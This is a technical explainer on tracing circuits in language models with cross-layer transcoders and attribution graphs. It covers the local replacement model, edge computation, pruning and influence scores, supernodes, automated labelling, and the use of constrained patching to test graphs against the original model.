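The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output swapped for the CLT's reconstruction and the attention mechanism left unchanged. This is a demanding test of the CLT because errors compound. A small error in the output at layer 2 changes layer 3's input, and with it the attention patterns and the features that activate. The CLT was also trained only on the original model's activations, so the further the residual stream drifts from them, the less it resembles the training data.

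With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted easily, so it was harder than a random sample. Even so, a replacement model that predicts a different token half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original's output on one particular prompt.

For a single prompt there is a remedy. Researchers can run the original model on the prompt, record everything it computes, and use the recording to build a local replacement model. It differs from the replacement model in three respects:

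- At each layer and token position, it adds back whatever the CLT got wrong. If one coordinate of an MLP output should be 5.0 and the CLT gives 4.4, the local replacement model adds a constant 0.6.
- It keeps every attention pattern fixed at the values from the original run.
- It also keeps fixed the numbers by which the model divides the stream during normalization.

On this prompt, the local replacement model reproduces all the original model's activations and logits exactly. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the features are good. A CLT that produced only zeros would match just as well, because the error terms would supply every MLP output in full. The match does not carry over to other prompts, since changing one word would make the recorded errors and attention patterns out of date. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor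 approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and departs from it further away. Experiments are needed to establish whether the two models respond alike to perturbations.

Fixing attention patterns and normalization makes the effects between features linear, leaving the features' own thresholds as the only nonlinear steps. However, the graph then shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did, which is a serious gap for questions about who did what to whom.

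### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node:

| Node | Number in the graph | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | One per token of the prompt | No | Yes |
| Feature | One per active feature and position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | One per MLP layer and position | No | Yes |
| Output | One per likely next token | Yes | No |

A feature that is active on two words gets two nodes, because it may have different causes and effects at each. An error node stands for the part of an MLP output that the CLT did not reproduce. It can influence later features and the output like any other source, but it has no incoming edges and no interpretation, so a researcher cannot trace an answer back past it.

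Building the graph requires choosing which next tokens to explain as output nodes. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) describes an open-source library of the same name that builds these graphs. By default, the library selects the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if a smaller number already accounts for 95% of the probability.

An edge measures the direct effect of a source node s on a target node t. If the source is a feature, the edge is its activation multiplied by a weight:

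edge(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

The weight, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight, adds up every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector:

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ eₜ · J(ℓ) dₛ(ℓ)

Here eₜ is the target's encoder vector and dₛ(ℓ) is the source's decoder vector for layer ℓ, where ℓ runs from the source's layer to the last one before the target's. The matrix J(ℓ) carries a vector from the source's position after layer ℓ to the target's position and layer. It is a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either stays at the same position in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by an attention weight and by that head's OV matrix. J(ℓ) also includes the fixed normalization constants. When the source is a token embedding or an error, the formula uses the embedding or error vector in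 place of the source's activation and its decoder vectors.

Along a path that goes through a single head, the edge reduces to

aₛ · A(t,s) · (eₜ · W_OV dₛ)

In an invented example based on the sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary, a feature for the name "Mary" has an activation of 2 at that word. The target is a feature at the final "to" that promotes "Mary" as the next word. A head at "to" places 0.6 of its attention on "Mary", and the product of the encoder vector, OV matrix and decoder vector is 0.5. If this is the only path between the two features, the edge is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6.

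The pre-activation of a feature, meaning its value before the threshold applies, is the sum of its incoming edges, plus a constant if the encoder has a bias term:

hₜ = Σₛ aₛ · w(s→t)

One formula in *Circuit Tracing* sums the weights alone, but the activations have to be included, as they are in the paper's definition of an edge. If the other edges into the "say Mary" feature are 0.3 and −0.1, its pre-activation is 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the feature activates with a value of 0.8. If the head had placed only 0.1 of its attention on "Mary", the edge would have been 0.1 and the sum 0.3, so the feature would have stayed off.

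An edge in an attribution graph is the part of the target's value that would be missing if the source contributed zero and everything else in the local replacement model stayed the same. The method therefore needs no second prompt to compare against, whereas the scores behind template-averaged circuits depend on how the experimenter corrupted each prompt.

The drawback is that the graph includes everything that contributed, even the uninteresting parts. When Wang and colleagues swapped in three unrelated names, the effects of anything the two versions of the sentence shared, such as the expectation that some name would follow "to", largely cancelled out. Those effects remain in an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues leave "boring" but necessary parts out of their diagrams by hand, such as features that represent the prompt being a maths problem. Hanna and colleagues' library partly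 solves the problem because it can also explain the difference between two logits. With "Mary" minus "John" as the target, a feature that raises both names' logits equally has no net direct effect on the output node.

### Computing the edges

There are too many paths to add up one by one. In GPT-2 small, a path can follow the residual stream or any of 12 heads at each layer, which makes 371,293 combinations over five layers, even before counting the positions it might pass through. A single backward pass, the procedure that normally computes gradients during training, sums them all. It starts from the target's encoder vector and carries it back through the residual connections and the fixed attention patterns to every earlier layer and position. The software blocks the gradient at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization constants, so the sum includes only the linear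 paths. Multiplying the result at each source by that source's decoder vectors and activation gives all the edges into the target.

Hanna and colleagues point out that these edge values are exact, given what the method holds fixed. Gradient methods such as edge attribution patching only estimate the effect of swapping a value, because the gradient passes through nonlinear functions. However, the exact values describe only the local replacement model.

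Each target needs its own backward pass, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. At Haiku's average of 235 features per token, a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 feature nodes, and well over a million pairs of them could have an edge between them. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes save time by computing the edges into the output nodes first, then the edges into features in decreasing order of their influence on the output. They stop before reaching the least influential features, so the graph has no edges into those.

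### One transcoder per layer or one for the whole model

Researchers can build the same kind of graph from per-layer transcoders. The edge formula is the same, except that each feature has only one decoder vector, but the graphs tend to have longer paths. Ameisen and colleagues compared per-layer transcoders with the CLT on the 18-layer model, using 10 million features for each. They calculated the average number of steps from the prompt to the output, giving more weight to more influential paths. On one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT.

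Much of the difference comes from repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT graph collapses them into features at layer 1. The repetition probably occurs because residual stream vectors get longer from layer to layer in many models, including this one. Normalization divides by that length, so information from an early layer fades unless later layers write it again. Per-layer transcoders represent each rewriting as a separate feature, while a single CLT feature can write to all later layers.

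Shorter paths leave fewer features to label and make it less likely that one missing feature will break the chain back to the prompt. But the original model may actually use seven steps, in which case the short path misdescribes it. In the same example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforcing each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. A simpler graph can therefore be less faithful, and only experiments on the original model can show whether it is.

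Error nodes also account for less of the influence on the output in CLT graphs than in graphs built with per-layer transcoders. The replacement score is the share of this influence that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes only through features, rather than starting at an error node. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders.

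These advantages cost memory. A feature in the first layer of an 18-layer model needs a decoder vector for nearly every layer above it, and on average a CLT has about nine times as many decoder weights as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Researchers also have to train all the layers together, whereas they can train per-layer transcoders a few at a time. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the computing time for two of Google's open models, in hours on a single H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia:

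| Model | CLT features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | About 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | About 3,844 |

A university group could do the smaller run, but the larger one is a bigger commitment. A CLT takes more compute to train per feature, but it needs far fewer features to reach a given quality. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs trained with the same amount of compute were better on some measures and about the same on others.

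In the joint review by several organisations, Lindsey and colleagues report similar results for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. CLTs generally gave higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters, although the per-layer versions were not dramatically worse. The review also covers several attempts to get the benefits of a CLT more cheaply:

- Adding a linear shortcut from input to output made per-layer transcoders more accurate on each layer. On GPT-2 it didn't produce better graphs, possibly because the shortcut also passes on errors from earlier layers.
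- Sharing decoder weights between layers saved memory and computation, but the results were only about as good as those of per-layer transcoders of the same size. Combining shared weights with the shortcut brought them level with CLTs, a result that the researchers were still investigating.
- They also trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further, so that the replacement model as a whole would predict the same tokens as the original. Its predictions did move closer to the original's, with the divergence between them falling from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score slipped from 0.723 to 0.705.

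The last result shows that a replacement model can get better at imitating the original while its graphs explain slightly less, so a transcoder's outputs alone are not enough to judge it.

The two groups disagree about how much it matters to shuffle the training tokens. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs came out significantly worse without shuffling. Thorough shuffling requires storing the activations first, which takes more than 130 terabytes for a billion tokens and all the layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers in the joint review found that skipping the shuffle made training less stable but hardly affected the final result. If that holds for larger models, it removes one of the main obstacles for groups without a large storage budget.

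### Open tools and the models they cover

Anthropic released circuit-tracer in May 2025. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it while in Anthropic's fellowship programme, supervised by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. A user loads a model and its transcoders, then passes in a prompt. The library returns the full set of edges and can display them in a browser. Earlier open software for feature circuits required a dataset and a measure of performance, so it was built for studying tasks. Hanna and colleagues used circuit-tracer to find a Texas step between "Dallas" and "Austin" in Gemma 2 2B, as the Anthropic team had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

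The software is now less of a constraint than the transcoders. As Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, version 0.3.1 works with any model in Transformers, the standard open library for language models, once the user has written a short mapping of its parts. But someone still has to train transcoders for every MLP layer. The page for version 0.5.0 in Python's public package index, PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, lists the following sets:

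| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | Yes | Yes, with 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3 (0.6B to 14B) | Yes | None listed |
| Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | Yes | None listed |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | None listed | Yes |

The small models don't need special hardware. Gemma 2 2B runs on the free 15-gigabyte GPUs in Google Colab, partly because the library can leave the transcoders' decoder weights on disk until they're used. This helps because a set of transcoders is often much larger than the model it approximates. For larger models, Hanna and colleagues recommend up to 40 gigabytes of GPU memory.

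Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for exploring model internals, runs the library on its own servers, so users can make graphs without writing code. Its *Circuit Tracer* page for Gemma 2 2B shows the Dallas prompt with per-layer transcoders selected. Per-layer transcoders alone should make the paths in such a graph longer than those in the published graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Graphs of this kind aren't available for most newer open models. In October 2026, Neuronpedia also hosted SAEs for models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, but these don't yield such graphs because an SAE can't replace an MLP layer. The main extension of the year was to attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced graphs for Qwen3 1.7B with a fifth type of node, for sparse features that replace the attention layers. For each of these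 nodes, Neuronpedia lists the pairs of features that led it to attend from one position to another. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University developed the method, which Neuronpedia offered only for Qwen3 1.7B at launch.

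## Pruning, grouping and labelling the graph

An attribution graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. The diagram that Hanna and colleagues made of the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B has 12 boxes. To reduce a graph to a diagram like this, researchers use an algorithm to remove the least influential nodes and edges, then group and label what is left, mostly by hand.

### Measuring a node's influence

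Ranking nodes by their direct edge to the output would discard many important features that act on it only through other features, so Ameisen and colleagues also count indirect routes. They put the edges into a matrix with a row for each target and a column for each source, replace each edge with its absolute value, and divide each row by its total. In the resulting matrix A, the entry A(t,s) is the share of node t's direct input that comes from node s.

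The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The entries of A² add up the strengths of all two-step paths, those of A³ all three-step paths, and so on. The sum over all lengths is the indirect influence matrix:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Edges only lead to later layers, so the series ends after a limited number of terms, and the formula on the right gives the whole sum with one matrix inversion. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output's row of B. If the graph has several output nodes, researchers average their rows, weighted by the probabilities of the tokens.

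Take a small graph with one token, two features (F1 and F2), an error node and one output:

| Target | Incoming edges | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Output logit | 3 from F2, 1 from F1 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| F2 | 2 from F1, 2 from the error node | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| F1 | From the token only | 1 |

F2 has an influence of 0.75 on the output. F1 has 0.25 directly and 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 through F2, for a total of 0.625. The error node acts only through F2, so its influence is 0.375. The token acts only through F1, and its influence is also 0.625. F1's direct edge is a third the size of F2's, but its total influence is nearly as large as F2's.

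Influence has no sign because it is calculated from absolute values. If F1's direct edge were −1 instead of 1, its influence would still be 0.625, although F1 would then push the logit down by one route and up by the other. This is useful for pruning, since a researcher would want to see such a feature, but it means that an influence of 0.625 can't be read as "F1 accounts for 62.5% of the logit". Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would hide inhibition.

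### Removing nodes, then edges

The pruning algorithm first ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they make up about 80% of the total. It then recalculates influence in the smaller graph and scores each remaining edge as

edge score = A(t,s) × influence of t

with the output's own influence set to its probability. It keeps the highest-scoring edges until they make up about 98% of the total score.

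In the small graph, the influences add up to 2.375. F2, F1 and the token together make up 84% of this, so with a node threshold of 90% the algorithm keeps these three and drops the error node. When it recalculates the shares, F1 counts as all of F2's input, though it supplied half. An edge threshold of 98% keeps all four remaining edges, but one of 90% would remove the direct edge from F1 to the output.

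With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. That often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Longer texts produce even larger graphs. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, graphed how Qwen 2.5 7B processes the transcript of a 14-turn conversation in which a chatbot goes from refusing a request to producing repetitive nonsense. They used a variant of the graph with SAEs at four layers and estimated edges. To keep it manageable, they trained features on the average activation over a whole turn, so each feature gets one node per turn instead of one per token. They estimate that this cuts a 10-turn conversation of 250 tokens from about 128,000 possible nodes to about 5,000. Their 14-turn graph still had 7,239 nodes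 and 10.4 million edges. Pruning at 80% and 98% reduced it to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. They then picked out a readable chain by hand, working backwards from the last reply.

### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores, each ranging from 0 to 1, to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes.

The replacement score is the fraction of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens through features alone. In the small graph, 0.625 of the influence starts at the token and 0.375 at the error node, so the score is 0.625.

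The completeness score looks at one node at a time. For each node with incoming edges, it takes the share of input that comes from features or tokens, then averages these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The output itself has a weight of 1. Only F2 receives anything from an error node, so

completeness = (1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.625 × 1) / (1 + 0.75 + 0.625) ≈ 0.84

Completeness partly counts a path that an error node interrupts, whereas the replacement score counts only uninterrupted paths. The two graphs of the "Examiner interviews" prompt had very different replacement scores (0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders) but almost the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78). Path length could account for much of the difference in replacement scores. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step, 64% of the influence remains after two steps but only 41% after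 four.

Researchers score a pruned graph by counting the removed nodes as errors. If F1 were pruned from the small graph, the replacement score would drop to 0 because no path would lead from the token to the output. Completeness would drop to 0.43, since F2 would still supply three quarters of the output node's input.

A high score doesn't mean that the features are understandable or that the original model works the same way. Scores also may not be comparable between long and short texts. Der and colleagues found that both scores rose with the number of turns across 300 conversations, but did not establish why.

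Finished diagrams usually have no scores. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score theirs because the diagrams leave out the "boring" parts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) does score finished diagrams, giving credit only to the features in its groups.

### How much depends on the threshold

Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to get graphs that people could read without losing important paths. The example code for Hanna and colleagues' library uses 95% for edges instead of 98%. For one prompt, which asks the model to complete the acronym of an invented "International Advanced Security Group", the node threshold had this effect:

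| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the pruning threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 removes 77% of the nodes and reduces completeness by 0.17. That is a good tradeoff for someone who has to read the graph, but there is no obvious threshold at which to stop pruning.

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, proposes pruning the same graph under many settings and seeing which edges survive. Each edge gets a stability score:

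s(e) = number of settings that keep e / number of settings

Edges that survive every setting form the "core", those that survive at least half are "contingent", and the rest are "noise". For example, an edge that survives six of nine settings has a score of 0.67 and is contingent.

Parekh varies the node and edge thresholds in opposite directions. If each setting were stricter than the one before, the core would be whatever the strictest setting keeps, and comparing settings would add nothing. One setting has a node threshold of 0.6 and an edge threshold of 0.99, so it keeps few nodes but many of their edges. Another, with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95, keeps more nodes but fewer of their edges.

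Parekh tested nine such settings on 50 short factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B and 20 in Llama 3.2 1B. On average, only about a third of the edges in one setting's graph also appeared in another's. A single pruned graph therefore reflects the choice of thresholds as well as the model. The calculation adds only 0.19 seconds, or 5.5%, to the time needed to build one graph.

Parekh reports that the core contained about one in 40 of the edges that survived at least one setting, and retained 81% of the full graph's influence in Gemma and 89% in Llama.

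These figures need some caution. Parekh defines influence retained as the summed size of the core's edges divided by the sum for the whole graph. But in one analysis the core carried 78% of the influence and the contingent edges 45%, which can't both be shares of the same total. The core also beat an equal number of randomly chosen edges on only 37 of the 50 Gemma prompts, which is surprisingly low if the core contains most of the strong edges. The one detailed count that matches the factor of 40 (625 core edges out of about 25,000) comes from three nested settings, so the core is just the edges kept at the strictest setting.

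An intervention gives better evidence. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the core's nodes with their values from a prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all nodes that survived any setting. The evidence for single edges is weaker. In a separate analysis, the correlation between an edge's stability and the estimated effect of removing it was only 0.29.

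CIRCUS also varies only the pruning, so an edge that survives every threshold could still be an artefact of the transcoder or specific to the prompt.

### Supernodes

Even a well-pruned graph contains many features that do nearly the same thing. On the prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The acronym depends only on the word starting with D, and all three features feed the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one unit, called a supernode.

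One reason for the duplication is feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns several narrow features where a person would expect one broad one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the CLT grew. Without grouping, a single step such as "say 'during'" can appear in the graph as many features that each contribute a little.

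In Hanna and colleagues' diagram of the Dallas prompt, 19 of the 22 features belong to five supernodes. The "Texas" supernode has six features, from layers 4 to 20. To draw an arrow between two supernodes, Ameisen and colleagues combine the edges between their members:

edge(S→T) = Σₜ f(t) · Σₛ A(t,s) / Σₜ f(t)

Here s runs over the features in the source group S, t runs over those in the target group T, and f(t) is the share of t's input that comes from outside T. Suppose one Texas feature gets 0.6 of its input from the Dallas group and none from other Texas features, while a second gets 0.2 from the Dallas group and 0.5 from other Texas features. The edge weight from the Dallas group to the Texas group is (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 1.5 ≈ 0.47. The second feature counts for less because half of its input is signal passed between features within the Texas group.

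The formula is exact, but the groups are a matter of judgement. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group features that fire in similar contexts, sometimes features that promote similar tokens, and sometimes features with similar edges, depending on the claim about the mechanism that the grouping is meant to support. They try to ensure that the members of a group promote one another and affect later nodes in the same direction. They also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They did not measure how coherent their groups were, and leave readers to check.

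Labels are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled some addition features when they relied on text samples alone. They thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it was specific to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Researchers can catch such mistakes in two-digit addition by running all 10,000 problems to see exactly when a feature fires, but they can't check a "Texas" feature against every sentence in which it might fire.

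Manual grouping also makes prompts harder to compare. Two graphs may both have a "Texas" supernode with few features in common, and the analyst must then judge whether the graphs show the same mechanism.

### Automatic grouping and labelling

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate both steps. They use the neuron circuits from their earlier work, though the method would also work with transcoder features. (*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* instead has a language model do the grouping, under written rules such as keeping features for a word apart from features that promote saying it.)

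Researchers usually label a feature from the text around the places where it fires and the tokens it directly promotes. Arora and colleagues found that this is often too narrow a view. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. They describe each neuron by an attribution profile instead, which has two parts:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

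output contribution to token j = m · ∂logitⱼ/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activation and xᵢ is the embedding of token i. The first part estimates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second estimates how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token.

Two neurons are considered similar if both their input and output profiles match. Their combined similarity is 2ab/(a + b), where a is the similarity of their inputs and b is the similarity of their outputs, with negative values set to zero. Two neurons that respond to "Dallas" but have opposite effects on "Austin" therefore get a similarity of 0. Arora and colleagues average the combined similarity over all the prompts on which both neurons appear, then run a clustering algorithm.

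With 64 groups on prompts about state capitals, practically no pair of neurons in the same group had wholly opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% of pairs under k-means, a standard clustering method. However, the groups are not sharply separated, with a separation score of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. Arora and colleagues also had to choose the number of groups by hand. Because the grouping uses a set of related prompts, it brings back some of the averaging that single-prompt graphs avoid.

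To label a group, one language model, the explainer, reads its profile and writes a description. Another, the simulator, sees only the description and the prompts, and predicts the profile's values. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. Arora and colleagues compared the explainer's labels with those of a human expert on eight supernodes that people had already picked out for the Dallas prompt:

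| Supernode | Inputs: expert | Inputs: model | Outputs: expert | Outputs: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| State | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Say "Austin" | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average of all eight | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The model matched the expert on inputs and did clearly better on outputs. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because Arora and colleagues used the best of 20 descriptions for each supernode and had another language model do the scoring.

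A label can predict a profile well without describing what the group does in the model, so they also switched groups off. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas prompt. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. When they switched off the group for the first token of a capital city's name, the model gave "Texas" a probability of 93.4%. Both results fit the labels, but switching off most of the other groups had little effect.

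The labels were less reliable on a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills. The model gave harmful answers 28% of the time. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as expected. Switching off another, labelled "medication safety deflection", should also have raised it if the label were right, but lowered it to 0%.

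## Testing the graph against the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so every edge in it is a hypothesis about the original model. To test these hypotheses, researchers change features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph implies.

### Constrained patching

Suppressing a CLT feature by subtracting its decoder vector at every layer it writes to, as the model runs, risks counting the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to the MLP outputs of layers 2 and 3. In the original model, layer 3 may have produced its part in response to what layer 2 wrote. Subtracting at layer 2 would then already weaken layer 3's output, and subtracting at layer 3 would remove the same contribution again.

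Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, MLP outputs and feature activations.
2. Choose the features to change, a factor M by which to multiply their activations, and a range of layers.
3. For each layer ℓ in the range, calculate a new MLP output from the recorded one: new y(ℓ) = y(ℓ) + (M − 1) · a · d(ℓ)
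4. Run the model again, holding the MLP outputs in the range at these new values and all attention patterns at their recorded values. The MLP layers after the range work normally and respond to whatever reaches them.

Here y(ℓ) is the recorded MLP output, a is the feature's activation and d(ℓ) is its decoder vector for layer ℓ. Setting M to 0 removes the feature's contribution, and setting it to −1 reverses its sign.

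Since step 3 uses only recorded values, no MLP layer inside the range can respond to a change in an earlier layer. Suppose the changed feature is in layer 1 and the range ends at layer 5. A feature in layer 3 will read a changed residual stream, so its activation will change too. But most of the usual later effects of that change are lost, because the researchers have already fixed the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5. The original MLP layers respond freely only from layer 6 onwards.

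Ending the range early leaves out what the feature writes to later layers, but ending it late overwrites the responses the researchers want to observe. In the "National Digital Analytics Group" example, the features for "Analytics" act mostly through other features in layer 13 and above. Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing them to level off as the end of the range approached layer 13, and then to shrink. For their diagrams of this prompt, they chose the range that gave each supernode its largest effect on the output, so the effects they report are maxima rather than typical values.

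Iterative patching is an alternative that recalculates the features inside the range after each change. This captures knock-on effects, but it requires converting repeatedly between activations and features, so errors build up. It is also a less independent test because it relies on the replacement model to calculate those effects.

### Which results are informative

In the invented example about John and Mary, a "Mary" feature contributes 0.6 to a "say Mary" feature whose pre-activation is 0.8. Setting M to −1 turns the 0.6 into −0.6 and the pre-activation into −0.4, so the "say Mary" feature switches off. If the range extends to the "say Mary" feature's layer, this result is guaranteed, because the attention patterns, the intervening MLP outputs and both features' vectors are fixed, and the experiment repeats the multiplication that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge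 that direct effects are still "nearly forced" to appear with other ranges.

The stronger test of the graph is whether inhibiting a feature has the predicted indirect effects. Suppose the graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting some token. Inhibiting A will reduce B almost automatically. Whether C and the token also fall depends on how the original model's own MLP layers respond, and the graph could be wrong about that. Even an effect on the output is partly automatic if A has a direct edge to it, as some of the "Michael Jordan" features do to "basketball".

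A small effect is also informative when the graph implies that it should be small. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two parallel routes to "basketball", one from the name and one from the word "sport". Suppressing the supernode on either route had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a smaller effect on the other supernode, as expected if the routes are separate.

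Some results support only part of an explanation. On the sum 36+59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one route for the last digit and another for the rough size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, which fits the two routes. Adding 9 to itself would explain the 8, but if the model did that, it should also have added 6 to itself and answered 92 when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, and it answered 91.

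### How closely the two models agree

Case studies show that some edges pass the test, but they don't establish how often edges pass in general. Ameisen and colleagues therefore made two broader measurements on their 18-layer model.

The first test compared influence in the graph with the effects of ablation. On 20 prompts, the researchers set each feature in the graph to zero over a range from its own layer to two layers later, and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Features that a graph ranks as more influential therefore generally have larger effects when ablated.

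Because the correlation compares ranks, it is a weak test of whether the graph gets the size of an effect right. It also ignores sign, so it can't distinguish excitation from inhibition. And since it includes pairs of features with direct edges, some of the agreement is built in. A feature's total influence on the output also predicted the effect of ablating it better than its direct edge or its activation did, which supports using total influence for pruning.

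In the second measurement, which compared the two models as wholes, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, kept attention patterns fixed in both, and compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have a normalized squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the figures are consistent with the local replacement model predicting changes of about the right size in roughly the right direction.

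The errors compound over later layers. The direction of the predicted change drifts gradually, but its size can be badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalization is responsible. The original model rescales the residual stream after a perturbation, while the local replacement model keeps dividing by the values recorded before it. Larger CLTs reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately but made worse errors in the size of the change, so better reconstruction evidently doesn't guarantee a more faithful mechanism.

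The distant effects that best test a graph are also the ones that the local replacement model predicts least well. The case studies may have succeeded partly because their tests were less demanding. They usually change a whole supernode at once and check only whether other supernodes and the output move in the expected direction. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation "very coarse", since in principle a graph predicts the effect of any feature at any layer on any other.

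### Pushing features below zero

Setting a feature to zero often has too little effect to change the model's answer, so Ameisen and colleagues commonly multiply its activation by −1 or lower. Similarly, when they insert features from another prompt, for instance to swap one entity for another, they often need to set the activations well above their usual level.

An invented example shows how much the factor matters. Suppose that the right answer leads by 3.0 logits, that one feature supplies 0.3 of this, and that effects simply add up:

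| Factor M | Feature's contribution | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| −1 | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| −5 | −1.5 | 1.2 |

At a factor of −5, the intervention subtracts six times the feature's original contribution. In the acronym example, suppressing the "say _A" supernode had only a minor effect on the output at −1 but a clear effect at −5. This supernode acts on the output only indirectly and contains a single feature, whereas "say D_" contains six.

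Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features play the roles shown in the graph, but that the interventions capture those roles incompletely. The range of layers intervened on may leave out part of what a feature writes. Similar features outside the supernode, or whatever the error nodes stand for, may keep doing the same job. The model may also compensate, as GPT-2 small does when its backup name movers take over.

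These explanations are plausible, but we can't tell from a strong intervention which is right, or whether the feature matters less than the diagram suggests. CLT features never have negative activations in normal use, so a factor of −5 may also put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. A changed answer then shows that the model is sensitive to that direction, but not that the feature's ordinary activation determined the answer. The result at zero is more relevant to that question.

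### The objection that CLTs skip steps

If the original model computes B from A and then C from B, a CLT could instead learn features that compute both B and C directly from A, because CLT features can write to all later layers. Its graph would then show separate steps from A to B and from A to C, rather than a chain from A through B to C. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the usual way of training CLTs encourages this.

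The clearest evidence comes from a tiny network whose algorithm the researchers wrote by hand. It has four inputs, each +1 for true or −1 for false, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

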